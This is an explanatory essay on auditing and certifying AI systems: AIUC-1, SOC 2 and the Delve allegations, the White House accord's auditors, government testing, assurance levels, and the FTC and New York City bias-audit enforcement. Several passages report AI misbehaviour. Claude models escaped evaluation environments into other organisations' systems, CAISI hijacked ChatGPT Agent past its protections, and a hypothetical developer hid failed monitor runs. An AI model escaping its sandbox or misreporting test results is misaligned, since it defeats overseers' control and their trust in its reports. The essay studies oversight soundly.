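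KPMG's AIUC-1 certificate covers one platform. The announcement's headline accurately refers to a certified "AI capability", but the text says that KPMG itself achieved certification, so a hurried reader could think the certificate covers every AI tool that KPMG uses on a client's accounts. KPMG also describes AIUC-1 as putting the EU AI Act and other frameworks into practice, but AIUC-1 is not a harmonised standard and gives no presumption of conformity.

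KPMG is more than a customer of the scheme. It is joining the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape the standard, and AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". Large users have useful knowledge to contribute to a standard. Nothing in the announcement suggests that KPMG received easier treatment, but the connection is a good reason to want the failure counts.

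### The case for accepting certificates

Cost is the best argument for these certificates and reports. If 100 customers each paid $20,000 to audit the same vendor, they would spend $2 million, mostly on asking the same questions. A single $60,000 audit would cost $600 per customer. The saving matters most to small buyers, such as a town with no one who could design a prompt-injection test. Vendors also benefit because they can reuse work from one scheme in another. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, points out that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can draw on overlapping controls, particularly in governance and data security.

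Certificates also give buyers a common list of requirements for comparing vendors, although the vendors' test totals are not comparable. Every vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate must show records of pre-deployment tests, sign-offs and risk assessments, whereas two vendors who fill in a form in their own words may give answers that have nothing in common.

The third advantage is outside review. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that accountants suit this work because their profession depends on independence and objectivity, which a strict licensing system enforces. That is a good argument for having them check whether records are complete and genuine, but it is less convincing for having them design the tests, which takes knowledge of how AI systems fail. AIUC-1 sensibly splits the work between technical testers and auditors. Separately, leading AI developers have promised the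 White House that they will hire outside auditors.

A current certificate with the right scope may be all a buyer needs for a cheap, low-risk product. For example, a firm buying software to tidy up its meeting notes would waste money on its own audit.

### The case against

The audited company usually chooses the scope of the audit, and has reason to choose what it expects to pass. It may have its newest agent certified and leave out an older one that most customers still use. According to Sensiba, each AIUC-1 engagement begins by defining the product or agent to be assessed, so buyers should first ask whether that is the product they are being offered.

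The audited company also pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports many exceptions risks losing the client to a more lenient firm. Financial auditors have always had the same conflict of interest, which professional rules, licensing and reputation limit but don't remove. KPMG advises companies choosing a SOC auditor to "always question prospective auditors on how they maintain strict independence", because a report that loses its credibility harms the company that bought it. The buyers who later rely on the report have no say in choosing the auditor.

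The way auditors are paid can become a bigger problem when their clients come through a software company. Some companies that sell tools for collecting audit evidence also refer their customers to auditors. An auditor that gets most of its work from one such company may hesitate to reject evidence gathered by the company's tool. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that an arrangement can threaten the auditor's independence if it limits the auditor's ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

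The most important objection for AI products is that every control can work while the product fails. For example, a vendor's rule might be to measure its legal assistant's error rate before each release and have a director approve the result. The assistant invents a court case in 15 percent of its answers, but the director approves the result, expecting customers to check the citations. The vendor follows the rule for all 25 releases in a year, and an auditor who examines every one finds no exceptions. The auditor's opinion is correct, but a lawyer who relied on it as evidence of accuracy would soon cite an invented case in court.

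Defenders of certificates can fairly answer that without the control there would be no record of the 15 percent. An honest vendor might also fix a problem once a director has to sign for it. But buyers benefit from the record only if they ask to see it.

AIUC itself recommended more than a general certificate for material or high-risk uses. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it said the process for these uses should end in a documented conclusion about the specific deployment. An accountable person would then decide whether to deploy the system or keep using it. A bank that bought a certified agent would still have to describe how it uses the agent, the boundary of the system, the tests and the remaining risk.

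### The allegations about Delve

These arguments all depend on the auditor having done the work. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower cast doubt on whether auditors had done so for customers of Delve, a start-up that sold software for obtaining compliance reports. The whistleblower, writing as deepdelver in *Delve*, published what they described as leaked reports and alleged that the company hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures its clients had never put in place.

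*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, summarises the accusations that evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the information security standard, was fabricated and that audit firms rubber-stamped the results. Delve disputes the claims and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to other platforms.

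Delve's explanation is plausible for part of a report. Many small software companies use the same cloud services and controls, so their descriptions of password rules, for example, will read much the same. Templates explain identical findings less well, because the samples, dates and exceptions should come from each company's own records. If half of all honest type 2 reports had at least one exception, the chance that ten unrelated honest reports would all have none is about 1 in 1,000. Comparing the underlying evidence would settle far more than comparing the wording.

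The allegations concern security controls, not AI safety tests, but they matter to buyers of AI, who often receive the same kinds of reports from the same young companies. IANS warns that if certifications prove flawed, liability and regulatory exposure may fall on the companies that relied on them. A vendor may also have passed on a bad report in good faith, since it paid for an audit and received what looked like an audit report.

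Accountants were worried before the accusations appeared. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported warnings from CPAs that the push for high-volume, cheaper reports could reduce quality and objectivity. The AICPA then planned to monitor peer review more closely, a process in which one accounting firm checks another's work. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the same journal, reported that from 1 June AICPA staff intended to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early.

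Buyers can also use the peer review system. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) notes that the AICPA has a public database with each firm's peer review status and the date of its latest review. Plante Moran, an accounting firm, also considers it reasonable to ask an auditor for its peer review report and about any relationship with a tool provider. A good result gives some reassurance, but peer reviewers examine only a selection of a firm's engagements.

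A buyer can also check the report against the vendor's own files. It could pick one control, such as testing before each model update, choose a release date at random, and ask for the original test record from that week. A vendor that keeps proper records should be able to find it within a day or two. This check would also make a fabricated audit much harder to defend.

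## Outside auditors for frontier developers under the White House accord

Six frontier developers have promised to hire outside auditors but have not said what the auditors will examine. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI of any kind.

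The accord is one page long, plus signatures, and commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. The wording below follows Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The companies set no dates in September. They agreed on some in December after meeting with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

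| Commitment in the accord | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop models from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and has problems fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
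| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports and oversees repairs | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

A company that ignores the accord faces no stated consequences, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves room for later laws (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

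California's attorney general could still sue a large developer under SB 53 if it wrote the accord's outside audit into its published safety framework and then skipped the audit, or if it made a materially false public statement about the auditor's findings on catastrophic risk.

The December dates require little from the auditors. Companies can meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts on 1 January may have no settled requirements to audit against. The auditor could help the company write its standards in the meantime, but would then be checking its own work. Because the standards are internal, the six companies could end up with six different sets.

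### What the accord leaves undefined

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two jobs. An evaluator tests models, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, while an auditor typically checks whether a company's controls exist and whether its staff follow them. Desai (2026) argues in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

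The accord also calls for an "independent" auditor without defining independence. US law is much more specific for auditors of listed companies' accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an audit firm may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits, the lead partner must step aside after five years, and a committee of the board hires the firm. Under the accord, a firm that designed a developer's monitoring software, or earned half its income from that developer, could call itself independent. The board committee under the accord receives the auditors' reports, which makes it harder for a manager to hide a bad finding, but the accord doesn't give the committee the power to choose the auditor.

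The text leaves the scope just as open. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples, so a company could add other risks or stop there. It also refers to controls "during training and deployment", so it is unclear whether the tests a company runs in between are covered. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems. An auditor who looked only at the controls on released products could have missed all four.

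The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the developer decides what they are intended to do. If a developer designed a monitor to catch 80 percent of break-in attempts and it catches 85 percent, an auditor can truthfully say that it works as intended. Under the accord, the auditor does not have to judge whether 80 percent was a sensible target.

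Finally, the accord names only the board committee as a reader of the audit report. The quoted wording does not require a company to show the report to the government, its customers or the public. EU regulators may learn more than the US government, because developers that follow the European Code of Practice must include available reports from independent evaluators in their Model Reports. It is debatable whether an audit of internal controls counts as such a report, but the AI Office should ask for it anyway.

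### How two developers could keep the same promise

Desai mainly argues that two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". Suppose developers A and B use identical software to detect agents that try to break into outside systems, and each hires an auditor in December.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's other work for the developer | Helped design its monitoring procedures | None |
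| Scope | One released chatbot | All frontier models, including unreleased ones that staff use |
| Evidence | Written procedures and 40 past alerts | The same, plus 300 staged break-in attempts |
| Finding | Staff handled all 40 alerts correctly | The software missed 45 of the 300 attempts |
| Readers | Board committee | Board committee, and a public summary |

B's auditor found a miss rate of 15 percent, plus or minus about four points. A's software has the same weakness, but its auditor could not have discovered it from the alerts, because missed attempts produce no alerts. Only A can announce a clean audit, so a customer who compared the two announcements would probably choose A, although B knows about its problem and can start fixing it.

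The accord therefore gives a developer a reason to prefer the weaker audit. It also puts careful auditors at a disadvantage, since the work B bought would take longer and cost more. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, makes this point. Its summary says a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

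To make audits comparable, Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the assessors' work. Reports should also state their scope and limits. In the example, these rules would require A to disclose that its auditor helped design the procedures and examined only one product.

Desai and Sullivan both have a commercial interest in stricter rules. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and Sullivan's firm is in the same business. Their interest is a reason to examine some of the proposals more closely than others, though it doesn't make the argument wrong, and the example of A and B works whoever presents it. Disclosure of scope and conflicts would put almost no burden on honest competitors. Compulsory accreditation could keep out small, unaccredited specialist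 groups that know a lot about how models fail, and send their customers to large established firms. Desai sensibly recommends accreditation only "where appropriate" and warns that an expensive process would exclude smaller developers.

The best defence of the accord's vagueness is that nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer, so detailed rules written in September 2026 might have locked in methods that evaluators would soon have had to abandon. That is a reason to be flexible about methods, but not to let a company hire whoever designed its controls to audit them, or keep the scope of the audit secret.

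### Government testing before release

The federal government also tests frontier models itself. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar order because of concerns about the policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes the new order as on its face a cybersecurity measure. It directs agencies to strengthen their defences, evaluate models' advanced cyber capabilities and share information about vulnerabilities.

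Under the framework that followed, a company can submit an advanced model for government testing up to 30 days before its public release. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, and that the threshold for which models it covers is classified. Participation is voluntary, and a company needs no licence or approval to release a model. This approach fits the administration's wider policy. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents earlier Trump orders as removing overreaching regulation.

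The government did not publish the framework at first. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release it and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access to frontier models. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the procedure. They could publish who may submit a model, what access testers get and what happens after a bad result without revealing the questions.

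The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws and combined them with a hijacking technique to get past the product's protections. The attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer systems the agent had access to in that session. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day.

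CAISI's work clearly made the product safer, but customers were already using it when CAISI found these flaws. Giving government testers access before release therefore doesn't guarantee that they will find a product's flaws before customers start using it.

### Why a government test is not a certificate

A vendor's brochure could truthfully say "tested by the US government before release" even if the testers found a severe weakness and the developer released the model anyway.

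A certificate also requires a decision that the product meets a published standard, and government testers may do only the testing. No official has to decide whether the model is safe enough, so customers have no such decision to rely on. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists classified benchmarking among the order's measures, and buyers cannot check a product against a secret benchmark.

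The version the government tests may also differ from the one released. If a developer updated its model on day 20 of a 30-day government test, officials would have at most ten days with the new version, and the developer could change it again before release. OpenAI made such an update partway through SecureBio's work. The tests also cover a limited range of subjects, so a model that performed well on a classified cybersecurity benchmark might still invent court cases or rank job applicants unfairly.

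A buyer who sees such a claim should ask which version the testers examined, what they looked for, whether they raised any concerns and what the developer changed. If the developer is not free to answer all of these questions, the buyer should give the claim little weight.

Government testing still has advantages over a private audit. The developer does not pay the testers, and they may know about classified threats that no private firm can study. But the government has its own interests, since it buys these models and wants American companies to stay ahead of China. It also could not count as the outside auditor under the December commitments, because the companies agreed to *hire* one.

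### Independent verification in the draft Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law, includes provisions on independent verification of frontier developers, but it imposes no duties on companies while it remains a draft. Legislation could fix several of the accord's problems by setting qualifications for verifiers, giving officials a right to read their reports and punishing developers that lie to them.

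California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

| Question | White House accord | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor assess? | Whether controls operate "as intended" | Whether the developer complied with the law |
| Who answers for the report? | Not stated | The lead auditor, who had to sign it |
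| Who can read it? | The board committee | The public in redacted form, and the attorney general in full |
| What if the auditor lies? | Nothing stated | A knowing misrepresentation of a material fact would break the law |

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have read the full report by Developer A's auditor and asked why it covered only 40 alerts. But an audit requirement proved difficult to pass. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the bill became law.

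The effect of a federal provision will depend heavily on what developers gain from passing. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A reward like that would persuade many developers to take part, but it would also give them a strong reason to choose a lenient verifier. A law that offered it would therefore need strong powers to inspect verifiers and remove bad ones. If verification only informed regulators, developers would gain less from choosing a lenient firm, but they would probably also be less interested in taking part.

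### Assurance levels and the access they need

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale that would show the difference between A's audit and B's. Its January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The right-hand column below gives examples of the access each level would require.

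| Level | What readers could rely on | Access the auditor might need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited assurance about particular systems, largely on the basis of what the developer supplies | Test accounts, and some unpublished documents and results |
| 2 | Firmer assurance that also takes in how the company works | Interviews with staff, internal risk assessments, and models with their safeguards switched off |
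| 3 | High assurance that depends much less on the developer's word | Original logs, code, unreleased models and records of how the company used its computers |
| 4 | Assurance strong enough to support an international treaty | Permanent access, and technical means of confirming that the records are complete |

Suppose a developer tests its monitor three times on 1,000 staged attacks, with 60, 45 and ten misses, and reports only the best result. At level 1 the auditor would read an accurate account of the last run and probably not learn of the other two. At level 2 an employee might mention the earlier runs in an interview. At level 3 the auditor would find all three runs in the original logs, unless the developer had deleted some of them. Only the continuous checks at level 4 would be designed to catch the deletion.

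AVERI recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It regards level 1 as roughly the best current practice, so even that would improve on what some companies do now. Levels 3 and 4 depend partly on tools that nobody has fully developed, such as ways to verify what a data centre has computed without exposing the developer's secrets.

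Developers can reasonably object that deep access creates its own risks. Each outsider who can reach a model's weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack. An auditor can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and taking away only conclusions, but that gives the developer more control over what the auditor sees. Deeper audits would also take time from safety staff who might otherwise be fixing problems, and few people have the skills to do them.

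The levels also do not show how much an audit covered, so readers still need a description of its scope. A developer could buy a level 3 audit of one chatbot's content filter and advertise the level, while a competitor's level 2 audit covered every model it had. Companies can also advertise SOC 2 reports without stating their scope.

The accord's signatories could use the scale without waiting for Congress. When naming its auditor, each company could publish the level and scope of the audit, and any other work the auditor has done for it, without revealing trade secrets.

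## What happened when test claims were checked

American regulators can act against a false safety claim without an AI-specific law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A vendor that advertises "blocks 99 percent of attacks" without having measured it breaks this rule, even if a later test confirms the figure. The vendor's best defence is therefore a dated record showing that it ran the test before making the claim.

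### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and other venues. In November 2024 the FTC accused it of making "false or unsupported claims" about them, as Inside Global Tech reports. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, Evolv had advertised that its Express scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles. It had also promised better accuracy than traditional metal detectors and a 70 percent cut in staffing costs. But the scanners missed some weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing, and set off many false alarms.

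Evolv insisted that Express was a "weapons detection" system and not a metal detector. The FTC's complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, called this purely a marketing distinction because the scanners detect only metal.

A university research centre tested the scanner in 2021, and a favourable version of its report was public. The BBC reported in 2022 that in the unpublished full version, the scanner had missed large knives in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42 percent). With so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 63 percent, but even one miss disproves a claim to detect all weapons. Evolv argued that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers. That is a fair reason to keep the details off a website, but a school could have read them under a confidentiality agreement before signing a contract.

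The buyer also needs to know which sensitivity setting produced each result. Suppose that on a normal setting a scanner misses ten of 24 knives and wrongly stops 50 of a school's 1,000 pupils each morning. On a stricter setting it misses two knives and wrongly stops 400 pupils. A vendor could truthfully advertise the two misses and the 50 false alarms, although no single setting gives both. China's standard deals with a similar problem by testing whether a chatbot answers questions it should refuse and whether it refuses questions it should answer.

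Under the settlement, Evolv had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. This was valuable because schools were generally locked into multi-year deals, according to PYMNTS's *FTC*. A school that signed in April 2022 had waited about 31 months for the right to cancel. The order gave no such right to stadiums or to schools that signed after June 2023. It also banned Evolv from making false claims about detection, false alarms, comparisons with metal detectors and its use of AI.

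Evolv replied that the inquiry was about past marketing language and that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology. Both points are compatible with the complaint, because a scanner can find most guns and still fall well short of an advertised claim that it finds everything.

A school needed only one fact from the test record, the share of large knives the scanner missed at the setting the school would use.

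### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' care for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Troutman Pepper (2024). A hallucination is an output that is false or misleading. The two limits are the same, since 0.001 percent equals 1 per 100,000.

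The figure means little unless the hospital knows which errors count as severe, who decides, and what the 100,000 refers to. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, that would be about 54 severe errors. If the rate instead referred to individual statements, and each summary contained 20, it would be about 1,080.

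The definition of "severe" could change the result just as much. Suppose reviewers find that a summary left out a patient's penicillin allergy, but a nurse noticed before anyone gave the drug. A company would count this error as severe if its definition covers any error that could cause serious harm, but not if it covers only errors that reached the patient.

A rate this low is also very hard to demonstrate. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 per 100,000. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. A hospital that checked 500 summaries and found no severe errors could rule out only rates above about 0.6 percent, which is 600 times the advertised limit. Software could check summaries faster, but someone would have to measure how many errors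 it missed.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, considered the advertised rates likely inaccurate and alleged that they may have violated the state's deceptive trade practices law. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. Pieces denied any violation and settled in September 2024. The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, which is a formal promise about the company's future conduct.

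Pieces must now clearly disclose how it defines any accuracy metric it advertises, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes the alternative of having an outside auditor substantiate the claim. The disclosure is probably more useful to a hospital, because an auditor could confirm an error rate of 1 per 100,000 under a definition that the hospital's own doctors would reject. Pieces must also ensure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its products.

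Pieces maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It told HIPAA Journal that the agreement concerned only that rate, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. In the release, Paxton had warned that AI companies that are not open about risks and limitations put Texans' safety at risk. Pieces has a point, since an allegation about an advertised rate is not a finding that patients were harmed. But its denial doesn't show that the rate was accurate, because the parties settled before a court examined any evidence. The agreement lasts five years, and Texas can rescind it after one year on request.

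Before buying, a hospital should have asked how many summaries reviewers had checked. If the number was far below 300,000, the evidence could not have supported the claim, however "severe" was defined.

### How New York City measures bias

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer is responsible for complying, although the vendor can arrange the audit.

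The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*. In the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city later supplemented with rules and guidance, this is the selection rate of one group divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. The hypothetical ranking tool in the discussion of the European technical file shortlisted 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women:

> Impact ratio for women = (240 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (300 ÷ 1,000) = 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80

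Women were therefore shortlisted at 80 percent of the men's rate. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between about 69 and 93 percent. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal differences that the totals conceal. In the city's own worked example, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.979, which is close to equality. Some of the example's results for non-Hispanic applicants look quite different:

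| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The last ratio is so unstable that selecting one more Native American woman would have raised it from 0.789 to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as Native American women do here. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio.

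An impact ratio does not cover age or disability. It also does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates, so a tool that selected people at random would score close to 1.00. Employers that share a tool can pool their records, so the data may come largely from other companies, and a first-time user can rely entirely on other employers' data.

### Why the audit has no pass mark

Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, regulators may look more closely if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's, a ratio of 0.8. New York City's Local Law 144 does not adopt this rule, and the city confirmed in June 2023 guidance that the law does not require employers to act on a poor result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

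Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the city refers such complaints to its human rights commission. The law relies on publicity, because applicants can avoid employers with poor results and employers can choose fairer tools. There is a reasonable case for not setting a minimum ratio. In the city's example, selecting one fewer Black man would lower the ratio for Black men from 0.806 to 0.797, and it would be odd for a tool's legality to depend on that. Employers might also treat a minimum of 0.8 as permission to discriminate slightly.

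Without a pass mark, however, the law depends completely on people seeing the results.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Few people could have seen the audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 for audits and for notices that tell applicants about a tool. Each student acted as a job seeker and spent up to 30 minutes per employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University students, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses.

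Gerchick et al. (2025) later found a similar pattern. They collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024, and had reports for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

Some of the 95 percent of employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy identical software. The first gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent, and an interview and a written test 30 percent each. The second gives the score and the interview 50 percent each. Only the first needs an audit, even though the second gives the score more weight.

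An outsider can't see those weights, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. *Null Compliance* is named after this situation. It lists seven possible explanations for a missing audit, which have different legal consequences under the city's rules.

| Why the audit or notice is missing | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an automated hiring tool | No |
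| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It posted the document where few people would find it | Possibly, since the audit summary must be clear and conspicuous |

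The employers' own answers point to the third explanation. Of the 26 that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* also describes how companies avoided the requirement soon after it took effect. Some of the employers that said the law did not apply are surely right, since many employers use software only to organise applications. But the 26 are a small and self-selected group, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to answer.

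There is also evidence that some employers withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

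Selective publication could easily produce numbers like these. If half of 100 audits contained a poor ratio, and employers published all 50 good audits but only two of the bad ones, about 4 percent of the published audits would contain a poor ratio. The published record is therefore weak evidence that hiring tools in the city are fair.

The law's penalties are low enough to make withholding results attractive. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so a year of violations would cost at most about $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the people suing. Connecticut's SB5 creates a better incentive by giving employers a reason to test their tools and keep the records. Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that SB5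 does not require bias audits, but courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they evaluate a discrimination claim.

A company choosing a hiring tool should ask the vendor for the lowest impact ratio in any audit of the current version, published or not. Public summaries left out poor results that this number would have shown.

### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and, unlike a student, can ask employers how they use a score. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective" after an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025.

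DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help it judge such cases.

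Some of these 17 potential violations may have an innocent explanation, but the gap between one and 17 is too large to attribute to small differences of judgement. It suggests that a regulator could have found many problems just by reading the published documents more carefully.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The low number is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants often don't know that software has ranked them, and some complaints may have been lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the department.

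The department argued that the city had given it an unsuitable job. Its commissioner at the time told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). That explains the weak reviews better than the misrouted calls, because fixing the call routing required no knowledge of AI.

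The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could settle many disputes over whether the law covers a tool, because officials could see whether a recruiter ever moves a low-scoring applicant forward. Enforcement may become tougher under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

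### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is also using its consumer protection powers to investigate developers of frontier models. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) quotes a spokesperson confirming that the agency is looking into potential consumer protection violations, in an inquiry that started in the summer.

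Each demand is more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) adds that people at other AI companies have received such demands too. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. The demands are for gathering evidence and do not mean that either company has broken the law.

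Investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its testers recorded. Suppose a developer advertises that its agent "never leaves the systems you give it", while an internal test record shows three escapes in 1,000 runs. The FTC could use the record to show that the claim was false and that the developer had reason to know it. If the developer had instead published the three escapes, with the version and date, the FTC would have little to call deceptive.

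Section 5 covers more claims than California's rule on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It applies to advertising about a chatbot's safety for children as well as to claims about cyberattacks. Other state laws can also cover both. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

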